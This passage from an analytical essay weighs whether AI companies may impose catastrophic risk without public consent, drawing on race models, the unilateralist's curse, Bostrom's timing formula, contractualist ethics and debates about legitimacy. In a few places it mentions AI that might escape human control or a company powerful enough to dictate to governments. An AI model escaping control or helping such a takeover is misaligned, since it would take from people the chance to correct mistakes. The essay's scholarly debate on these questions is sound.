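The worst disasters would kill developers and their families too, as developers can point out, but this does little to narrow the gap between their interests and everyone else's. A company with 5,000 employees employs less than one millionth of the world's population. If each of their lives is valued at $10 million, a 5 percent risk of losing them all reduces the developer's expected gain of $1.85 trillion by only $2.5 billion.

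This arithmetic is a little unfair, because people don't treat their own deaths as a business expense. An executive would probably refuse a 60 percent chance of dying, whatever the profit, so shared danger should prevent the wildest gambles. But executives at a successful company might gain a fortune and a place in history, which gives them reason to accept more risk than a bystander who faces the same danger and gains only a cheaper phone bill. Executives might also escape lesser disasters entirely, such as a cyberattack on hospitals in another country.

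In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. One reason is that a person may die during a 30-year wait for a safer system, while humanity as a whole can wait that long.

### One mistake among five laboratories

Developers who consider every downside and care only about the common good may still do harm, because they can disagree about the facts and any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

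If each of five laboratories has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project safe, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each laboratory's chance of error and N is the number of laboratories. This can happen even if no laboratory is greedy or especially optimistic, because one laboratory's mistake is enough for the project to go ahead.

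Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 41 percent figure depends on the errors being independent. AI laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would be only 10 percent. The true figure would be between 10 and 41 percent.

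If the five laboratories voted, and none went ahead unless at least three agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 41 percent to about 0.9 percent, again assuming independent errors. Laboratories that cannot hold a vote can each be more cautious. A laboratory about to act alone should ask why the others have not acted, and go ahead only if the project still looks worthwhile assuming its own estimate of the benefit is the highest. In one version of the model with four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as its typical error.

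Requiring everyone to agree would be a mistake. If five laboratories each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, and any one of them could veto it, the project would be blocked 41 percent of the time. Giving outsiders a say in research by granting every affected group a veto would likewise stop many projects that most people would want.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project favours the optimists, because people who judged it harmful may never have developed that ability. This is a serious problem in AI, because somebody who thinks building superintelligence is a terrible idea is unlikely to run a company that tries to build it.

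*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without society's agreement mostly do good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The record of mavericks is also a weak guide to research that could kill everyone, because societies survived the past failures and could learn from them.

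### Races and the fear of someone worse

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of *enmity*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

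If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is the highest possible capability. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the results of the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
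|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Fewer and friendlier teams are much safer in this example. Information increases the risk because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to drop its precautions. The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts, since its teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and face no regulator.

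*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and stop. It begins with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

In the model, if each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the risk of disaster equals the growth in profit a company would expect from continuing while its rival stood still. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes, and if they trust each other too little, they always do. This supports better monitoring between companies. But the companies consider only their own profits, so even perfect cooperation would not protect outsiders very well. If one more year of development raised profits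 by 10 percent, a company might continue at a risk of nearly 10 percent a year.

Developers who take the danger seriously commonly defend their work by saying that if they stopped, someone worse would take the lead. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. The defence can be correct. If a developer with a 5 percent risk displaces one with an 8 percent risk, the world is $3.1 trillion better off in the first case above, even though the project still has a negative expected value.

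But the defence holds only if the rival would really build the system, the rival would be more dangerous, and joining the race does not make everyone else hurry. If five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. Caution also makes it harder to win. In the race model with five teams and μ at 2, if four teams accept a 60 percent risk and the fifth takes every precaution, the careful team wins only about 3 percent of the time.

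The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story, told by Bostrom and colleagues, shows how hard it is to judge a rival. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb.

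Stopping alone may also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They cite this as a reason for an international agreement to halt the work. A developer that is ahead could instead spend its lead on safety work and resume when a rival catches up. If it claims to be racing only to keep someone worse from winning, it should be willing to do this.

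### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, a year's delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighed the benefits of faster growth against the risk that AI kills everyone. Whether the risk is worth taking in that analysis depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already live well.

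Jones (2025) summarised in a set of slides how much risk of extinction from AI people should accept in return for much faster growth. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should accept a 33 percent risk. If extra income loses its value faster than that, as many economists assume, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less, because people would value a longer life more than additional consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would be about 25 percent even under this second assumption. The strongest argument for haste is therefore medical, since somebody who would otherwise die of cancer would be exchanging a risk they already face for a risk from AI.

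Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, and the choice is between building it now and never, building it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

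A more realistic choice is between building it now and building it later, when it may be safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 5 percent risk, the best choice is to launch at once, because a year of waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point while about 2.5 percent of people died of other causes. With a 20 percent risk the best delay is eight months, and with a 50 percent risk it is nine years.

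Bostrom adds that safety research will probably go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up and make a later advance more sudden. He does not draw a policy recommendation from the models.

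Bostrom's results depend heavily on the reward he assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. With a 20 percent risk, the best delay in the formula would grow from eight months to almost 11 years. With a 5 percent risk, launching at once would still be best, so his argument does not depend entirely on the hope of living for centuries.

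Average life expectancy also doesn't show who dies and who benefits. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would slightly raise the average, but almost nobody would call it an improvement. Bostrom's later models reduce this problem by giving extra years less value in an already long life, though they still give no weight to people not yet born.

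Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that omission reckless and objects that Bostrom ignores what people want and whether they consent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter argued that the answer follows trivially once the model allows gambling everything on longer lives for people now alive. Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view as the whole truth, but that working out what one part of morality implies is worthwhile. He added that governments already care far more about living citizens than about distant generations.

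Other commenters asked why ordinary medical research could not extend life without the danger, and pointed out that AI might produce lives worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but thinks it has been slow so far. The models leave out servitude, and including it would strengthen the case for waiting. The argument still shows that delay does harm. It is a much weaker reason for any particular company to hurry, because a company that gains a few months saves lives only if everybody gets the cures sooner as a result.

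### Who would bear the gains and losses

No one knows how the gains from advanced AI would be divided, but the first case above can illustrate an unequal division. Suppose employees own a fifth of the developer and investors own the rest, effects outside the company fall equally on everyone in the world, and the company's home country has 4 percent of the world's people, as the United States does.

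| Group | Share of a $4 trillion success | Share of a $100 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 40% | 0.8% |
| Employees | 10% | 0.2% |
| Other people in the home country | 2% | 4% |
| People in other countries | 48% | 95% |

On these assumptions, the average outsider expects to gain about $230 from the chance of success and lose about $600 from the chance of disaster. If success is worth $10 trillion, outsiders receive 80 percent of the gain, and the average outsider has an expected net gain of about $320.

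Investors chose the risk, can sell their shares, and cannot lose more than they invested. Those who also own shares in many other companies have more reason to care about a disaster, because it would destroy the rest of their savings. Employees are paid even if the project fails, and they know more about the danger than investors do. They can leave, but the risk would remain, and they might eventually lose their jobs to a system that automates AI research.

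Workers in other industries could lose even if the project succeeds. A net gain of $4 trillion might consist of $5 trillion in profits, lower prices and better medicine, minus $1 trillion in lost wages. The workers who lost their jobs would bear that loss unless a government taxed the winners to compensate them. Workers who kept their jobs could benefit from the lower prices without losing wages.

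The table probably overstates how well people in other countries would do. Profits, taxes and new jobs may stay mostly where the company is, and foreigners cannot vote for the government that might regulate it. But they may also have the most to gain from medicine. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite being younger. This argument depends on the assumption that the treatments would reach them, and Bostrom's paper does not cover how benefits would be divided between countries.

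Future generations could receive almost all of the gain or suffer almost all of the loss. Human extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent the births of everyone who might have lived after them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that policies should not impose concrete harm on living people for such speculative benefits. That is a good reason to distrust precise calculations about the distant future, but it is less persuasive about extinction, because nobody needs a detailed forecast to know that extinction would leave no future generations.

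### Two schemes for spreading the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The best time to ask for this promise is early, when it costs little because no company confidently expects such profits.

Suppose the developer promised to give away half of any profit above $500 billion. After a success it would give away $750 billion and keep $1.25 trillion. The money would come to about $90 for each person in the world, or much more per recipient if it went only to the poorest. But the developer would still expect to gain $1.14 trillion by going ahead, so the promise would hardly change its decision. The world's expected loss in the first case would still be $1.2 trillion, because the promise moves money between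 people without making a disaster less likely. The developer would also pay nothing after a disaster, when outsiders would need help most. And a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to break its promise.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership instead. Companies would develop advanced AI within a framework set by a government, with stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation, and shareholders from many countries. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that the shareholders could include foreign governments as well as individuals, and the scheme could involve one company or several. Bostrom regards the present system as an imperfect version of this model, and says he is not strongly convinced of the proposal.

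The main advantage of shared ownership is that it relies on property law, which already exists and which investors trust. It could also reduce enmity, because a country that owns part of the leading company has less reason to fear its success. In the race model, lower enmity makes everyone safer. Owning shares also gives workers some insurance if the company replaces their jobs.

The scheme does much less for people without savings, who cannot buy shares. Those who can buy them pay a price that already reflects the expected profits, so they gain a windfall only if AI does better than the market expects. A government could buy shares for all its citizens, but the poorest governments could afford the fewest.

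Unlike the Windfall Clause, wide ownership could change the decision itself, since shareholders who expected to bear the losses could vote against a reckless project. But shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, so people who own none have no vote, even though they may face the same danger.

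## Does anyone have the right to impose this risk without consent?

Two questions help determine whether a project wrongs the people it endangers without giving them a vote: when is it wrong to expose people to a risk, and who is entitled to decide? Someone can be right that a risk is worth taking without being entitled to impose it. For example, a surgeon may be right that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it without the patient's consent.

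### If every risk needed consent

People have a right not to be killed, but this right is hard to extend to every risk of death, because almost everything people do exposes somebody to some risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that if every risk needed actual consent, any resident of a town could forbid all the others to drive, and anyone could stop a neighbour heating a house with coal. Everyone could then block everyone else, which philosophers call the *paralysis problem*. This problem defeats the simplest complaint about AI research, that nobody asked the public, because the same complaint applies to driving.

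In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a believer in rights could defend a threshold below which people may impose risks without consent. If stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, it is hard to see why imposing a small chance of serious harm would not violate the rights of the person put at risk. But a right against every risk, however small, would forbid almost any action. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that this paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can explain which threshold matters morally. Small risks also add up. If a thousand projects each had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, the combined chance would be about 1 percent.

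People have set thresholds for such risks anyway. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. According to one disputed later account, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. A 1 percent risk is more than 3,000 times larger. Yet road accidents kill about one in 8,000 Americans each year, which is a lifetime risk of roughly 1 percent, and few people think driving should be illegal. The size of a risk doesn't settle whether it is wrong to impose it, because it also matters what people get in return and whether they would all die at once.

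### What people get in return

Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they paid for any harm. He worried that everyone would then live in fear of injury, including the many who would never be injured and so never compensated. He also saw that compensation that only covers the harm leaves all the profit with the person who imposed the risk, whereas someone free to refuse the risk could have bargained for a share.

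After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation. A developer could pay in advance, but Jones's calculation gives $100,000 per person for a 1 percent risk of death. For eight billion people, that would be $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output and more than ten times what any company could pay.

The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed in 1972 that liability should depend on whether risks are mutual. Motorists endanger one another about equally, so a careful motorist who injures another should owe nothing. A pilot who crashes into a house should pay even if nobody was at fault, because householders pose no comparable danger to pilots. By this standard, the leading AI developers may have little reason to complain about one another, but a farmer in Bolivia poses no comparable danger to any of them. Fletcher was explaining who should pay after an accident,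 not who may take the risk. Still, the lack of mutual risk seems to be a large part of why people find private AI development unfair.

Hansson argues that a risk is not acceptable merely because somebody's benefit outweighs it, since that rule would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. He gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only available repairman carries a 90 percent chance of killing him. Releasing the gas would spare him but expose 10,000 neighbours to a risk of one in 1,000 each, so about ten of them would probably die. Sending him in minimises the expected number of deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse because it would be unfair to him.

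Hansson allows people to exchange risks, because requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would bring back paralysis. A pedestrian, for example, gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving. In an exchange, you accept the danger from my car because I accept the danger from yours. You may also accept some pollution from a factory whose products you never buy, because people elsewhere live beside the factories that supply you. Hansson's final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking ...". He requires the system to be equitable because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to one class of people and leave them barely better off than they would be outside it.

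Under this rule, a developer must be able to justify the risk to each person exposed to it, and pointing to an enormous total benefit is not enough.

### One gamble, several verdicts

Suppose an AI project has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. Otherwise, it produces a treatment that gives everyone 20 healthy years on top of the 40 they have left on average. Including the risk of extinction, average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 59.4, which is 99 percent of 60. Anyone who judges the project only by expected years of life should approve it, even if only one person in 40 would receive the treatment.

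*Contractualists* refuse to add up gains and losses across people in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A contractualist compares the complaints of individuals, so a small benefit to millions cannot simply outweigh a terrible loss to one. People exposed to a risk can complain only of a chance of harm before the outcome is known (*ex ante*), but afterwards (*ex post*) the victims can complain of the harm itself. In 1998 Scanlon thought that a harm's low probability did not weaken the complaint against it, though he later changed his mind.

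Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. In one case, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About 1,000 children would probably die if doctors used the second vaccine, but Frick thinks they may use it because it gives every child the better prospect. To agree, someone who judges by the outcome has to explain why a child who died does not have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Rüger, another philosopher, rejects Frick's view and thinks contractualists should amend the ex post view instead.

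The table applies each approach to the AI gamble, first if everyone receives the extra years and then if some people never do.

| Approach | Everyone receives the extra years | Some people never do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up years of life | Go ahead | Go ahead if more than about 2 percent of people receive them |
| Compensation | Go ahead only if the extra years count as payment | Stop |
| Mutual risk (Fletcher) | Unfair to outsiders | Unfair to outsiders |
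| Fair exchange (Hansson) | Go ahead if people also share the other gains fairly | Stop |
| Contractualism, ex ante (Frick) | Go ahead | Probably go ahead |
| Contractualism, ex post, with complaints at full strength | Stop | Stop |

Frick and Hansson disagree most about people who would never receive the treatment. An average such person loses 1 percent of 40 years, or about five months, if the project goes ahead. Someone who would have received the treatment loses an expected 19.4 years if the project stops. Comparing these complaints one by one favours going ahead, unless something besides years of life counts. On Hansson's rule, the project is wrong because it offers the excluded people nothing. A promise to share the benefits therefore matters much more on Hansson's view than on Frick's.

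On the ex post view, each victim of a disaster would have lost 40 years of life, while each person would lose only 20 if the project stopped. The strongest complaint is therefore against the project. If the treatment added 60 years instead of 20, the strongest complaint would be against stopping.

Some ex post contractualists discount a complaint about a risk by the probability that anyone will suffer the harm. If everyone in the world faced an independent 1 percent risk of death, about 80 million people would almost certainly die, so the complaint would keep nearly its full strength. If there were instead a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 99 percent chance that nobody does, the complaint would shrink to a hundredth of its full strength. A 1 percent risk of human extinction would then be easier to justify than the near-certain deaths of 80 million people, which most people would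 think is backwards.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, suggests a problem with measuring the harm of death in years of life lost. Its writer would rather die knowing that the rest of humanity will live. If people care about what happens after their deaths, each of them loses more by dying along with everyone else than by dying while others live, and counting years omits that extra loss.

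Hansson gives a statistical reason to treat such a gamble differently. A government that always chooses the car safety rule with the fewest expected deaths will save lives in the long run, because luck evens out over thousands of accidents, but luck cannot even out after a nuclear war or an extinction. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also separates routine risks from the one-off, large-scale risks that Frick studied. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that people could not realistically repair. That principle would rule out the AI gamble no matter how large the reward, but it might also rule out a desperate gamble to save humanity from something worse.

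The example also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer project, which is central to Bostrom's argument about timing. Stopping this one would then only delay the benefit for most people, and only those who died in the meantime would lose the whole 20 years.

People who benefit from a risk haven't necessarily consented to it. The essay on aggression compares developers to somebody who drags a short-sighted stranger into an alley, drugs him and corrects his eyesight with a laser. The stranger may see better afterwards, but the choice was his to make. The comparison is strong for acts that can be done one person at a time, but a city can't chlorinate its water supply that way. The city doesn't need every resident's agreement, because the residents have given a public body the authority to decide for them. A defender of private AI research therefore needs to explain where a company gets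 comparable authority, or why it doesn't need any.

### Who should have a say?

Premise 6 of the argument against closed research, that people ought to have a say in decisions they cannot escape, is a narrower version of the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this principle can be circular. Suppose the people of an island vote on releasing a gene drive that would spread to the mainland. The mainlanders are affected, and so entitled to a vote, only if the islanders approve the release, so nobody can know who should vote until the votes are counted. This is a form of the *boundary problem*, the difficulty of deciding democratically who belongs to the group that decides.

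Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He recognised that this would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the principle, because it would require a world government to settle local disputes.

The circularity matters much less for a project that might kill everyone or lengthen everyone's life. Going ahead exposes all eight billion people to the danger, and stopping denies them all the chance of a longer life, so the same people have a claim to a vote either way. Organising that vote would be extraordinarily hard, but for practical rather than logical reasons.

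The main rival view is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a vote only to people who must obey the rules in question. It explains why a resident of Lyon should have a vote on French taxes but not on German taxes or a new bakery across the road, even though she might lose a job because of a German tax cut. An AI company makes no laws and cannot send anybody to prison, so on this view it can do its research without anyone's vote. People get their say by electing governments that can regulate the company.

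This view defends private enterprise neatly but fits the worst AI scenarios badly. If a company became powerful enough to dictate to governments, as Stix and colleagues feared, everyone would be subject to its decisions and so entitled to a vote, but by then the vote might be worthless. The principle also has little bearing on extinction, since killing people is not a way of making them obey rules. A company would then need people's votes to tax them but not to risk their lives, which would be strange.

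Neither principle works well for people who have not been born. They cannot vote, and today's decision helps determine which of them will exist. If it leads to extinction, there will be no future people to object. Somebody could speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales, but they could never dismiss a commissioner who served them badly. Giving each future person a proxy vote would not work either, because there may be so many of them that the living would lose every election. A more workable approach is to treat their interests as a limit on what the living may choose, much as a constitution limits a parliament. That would count heavily against risking extinction, but it would give little guidance on how quickly to develop safer AI.

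### Aggression, tyranny and legitimacy

The essay on aggression argues that building AGI carries a real risk of killing people who never agreed to it, and that even an AGI that did exactly what its makers intended could reshape the world around their values, which many people don't share. It concludes that people, institutions and nuclear-armed states might use extreme measures to stop AGI from being built. The essay asks readers to imagine all eight billion people walking past a developer who is about to switch on a well-behaved AGI, each free to shoot the developer without punishment. Its writer guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person walked past.

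This guess may be right, but it doesn't show that the developer is in the wrong. Giving every person a gun gives every person a veto, and almost nothing would go ahead if any one of eight billion people could stop it. Someone might also shoot a doctor who was about to switch on the world's first vaccine factory. The example shows only that unanimous consent is impossible, which the paralysis problem had already established.

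The second step is more original, because it applies even if the technology is safe. Most safety research aims to make AI do what its developers intend, so its success gives no reassurance to people who dislike those intentions. The essay recommends building specialised tools, such as AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and leaving the choice of goals to people. A commenter replied that the fear depends on one company pulling far ahead. If Google built an AI that served only Google, somebody else could sell one that served its customers, and people would buy that instead. Hanson describes a takeoff with many competitors in this way, and if he is correct, the danger of one set of values taking over is much smaller.

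"Aggression" is also a misleading word for what developers do. An aggressor usually means to harm or dominate somebody, and the victim may use force in self-defence. The commenter warned that treating technical progress as a prelude to attack would supply a pretext for almost any pre-emptive war. The essay's prediction that frightened states might bomb data centres is a reason to be careful with the word. If the risk is real, "recklessness" describes the wrong better and doesn't invite a violent response.

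In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres writes that AI companies praise democracy but have never asked the public whether it wants what they are building. Torres calls the companies' behaviour "a form of tyranny". In 2016 Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the company was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, which it never created. He added, in stronger language, that if he were an outsider he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

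Torres offers an analogy with a fertiliser company whose chief executive announces that a new product might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, yet AI executives make comparable statements about their own work and carry on. The analogy is effective because it relies on the developers' own estimates of the danger. But it leaves out the benefits of AI, since better fertiliser would not be worth such a risk. A vaccine that might save or kill millions would be a fairer comparison. Because a vaccine's manufacturer doesn't decide alone whether to give it to everybody, this comparison also supports Torres on who should decide.

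Other parts of the essay are weaker. Torres infers from opinion polls that the public would vote to end the whole enterprise, but people who dislike chatbots and data centres may still want AI to cure cancer. Torres also devotes much of the essay to executives' supposed wish to become digital "posthumans". This hardly affects the argument, because a company that risked everyone's lives for ordinary profit would need just as much justification.

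Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that private AI companies lack legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully. A company cannot earn this through good performance alone. Social media platforms let far more people speak and organise than newspapers did, but people still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, which resembles a court and publishes reasoned decisions about what users may post. Abiri thinks such a body can make individual decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta having that power in the first place. The "constitutions" that AI developers write for their models have the same limitation, because no political community wrote or approved them.

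Abiri proposes that public institutions set the important rules, that companies give reasons ordinary people can understand, and that anyone affected can obtain an independent review. These are sensible remedies when an AI system wrongly removes a post or rejects a job applicant. They are less useful against a catastrophe such as extinction, which would leave nobody to appeal. Abiri also uses "legitimate" in a sociological sense, which depends on whether the public trusts a company, however reckless or careful it is. Public trust is good evidence about whether people will tolerate a decision, but a company could have that trust and still lack the right to decide.

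### The freedom to build things

If inventors had needed everyone's consent, kings, guilds and established firms could have blocked the people who threatened them. Johannes Gutenberg began printing in the 1450s without public consent, although printing helped to spread the Reformation and changed the lives of people who could not read. The public didn't vote on the internet either, although an elected government paid for much of the early work. Where rulers did require permission to print, they often used that power to silence critics. England licensed its presses until 1695, and few people now regret that the law lapsed.

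In a free society, a lawful business therefore needs no special permission by default. The commenter on the aggression essay valued this default and pointed out that technological progress has been one of the main reasons living conditions have improved. The default also reasonably puts the burden of proof on those who object to a product, because an inventor often cannot show in advance that it is harmless, while the public can usually ban it once somebody shows that it is harmful.

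Elected governments can also intervene, so if a legislature knows about AI research and allows it, a developer can reasonably claim to be acting within rules that citizens control. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) doubts that this describes the United States. He recounts that President Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down, then brought their leaders to the White House to sign a voluntary accord. Austin objects that none of this came from a legislature, a transparent process or a public vote.

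That complaint about the process is fair, but an elected president wanted the companies to continue, so they have some democratic backing. American voters who object can vote against the president's party. People in other countries can't, though they make up about 96 percent of those who would die in a global catastrophe. They therefore have a much stronger complaint about the lack of consent than Americans do.

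In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues more broadly against the popular idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He says much AI doesn't exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval. Wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and take time and money, which would be unfair to people who have little of either. He adds that the public can overlook important moral problems, and that taking part in meetings does not remedy the injustices that lead people to demand a say. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern on the public's behalf more democratic.

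Himmelreich's argument is convincing for most AI. A hospital choosing software to schedule its nurses doesn't need a citizens' vote, and the people with time to discuss the choice may be unlike the patients. The argument is less convincing for research that could endanger the whole world. No existing institution represents everyone at risk, so a global decision would not duplicate an existing process. His preferred remedy also requires agencies to know what the companies are doing. But his argument suggests that "a say" should usually mean a competent regulator answerable to voters rather than a direct vote.

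*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that people should tolerate "some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. He also rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

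Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make this choice and that most people would refuse the trade. But Altman's position was narrower than this reply suggests, because he made an exception for the gravest dangers, such as people seriously losing control of AI. For scams and hacks, his position is close to Hansson's exchange of risks. People put up with email fraud because they want email, and the police and the courts can deal with much of the damage. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much the victims of AI-assisted fraud benefit from AI, and a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may benefit very little.

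Altman's other statements leave it unclear where his authority comes from. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as saying that the governance of AI "belongs to humanity as a whole" and that people should not trust any one person with it. He added that OpenAI's board could fire him. It did in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. According to Fortune (2025), he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2025 that he wanted OpenAI's models to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", and that he was the person to hold accountable. His offer to be held accountable is valuable, but it doesn't make his authority legitimate. He and his board choose the weights, and estimating what people think is no substitute for letting them decide.

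### Does the argument prove too much?

If private AI research is wrong because it changes the lives of people who never agreed to it, then so was developing the steam engine, the car and the internet. Someone who objects to AI research but accepts those inventions must find a relevant difference. Critics of AI development usually point to its irreversibility, its scale or the lack of any way to opt out.

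None of these is enough alone. The printing press was irreversible once Europeans knew how to print. Industrialisation reached every continent and warmed the planet. The internet was hard to opt out of, and the aggression essay itself observes that someone without it in 2023 would have had trouble finding a job, a house or a date. The essay also concedes that the world cannot hold a referendum on every invention.

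Combining the three features doesn't obviously help either, since industrialisation had all of them. Industrialisation did not, however, carry a serious chance of killing everyone before anybody could respond. Factory owners did terrible harm to their workers, but the survivors could organise, vote and pass laws against child labour. Some of those laws came decades late and still did a great deal of good. The relevant difference is therefore whether people could correct the mistake, which depends on how fast the harm arrives as well as how bad it is.

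This test would not require outside consent for most AI research. A chatbot that writes dull articles or puts illustrators out of work may do real harm, but voters can respond with taxes, regulation and welfare. The victims of the attack on Hugging Face could not opt out, but they could rebuild their servers and seek a remedy. When a system's own developers think it might escape human control, training it may leave people no chance to correct a mistake. The case for outside consent is strong for such training but weak for chatbots, and Torres weakens the strong case by objecting to both in the same terms.

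The test also depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is gradual, as Christiano describes, governments could learn from smaller disasters, so advanced AI may resemble industrialisation after all. They could not learn this way if takeoff lasted only a few months inside one company. Disagreements about whether developers need the world's permission are therefore often about the returns to research, which affect the speed of takeoff.

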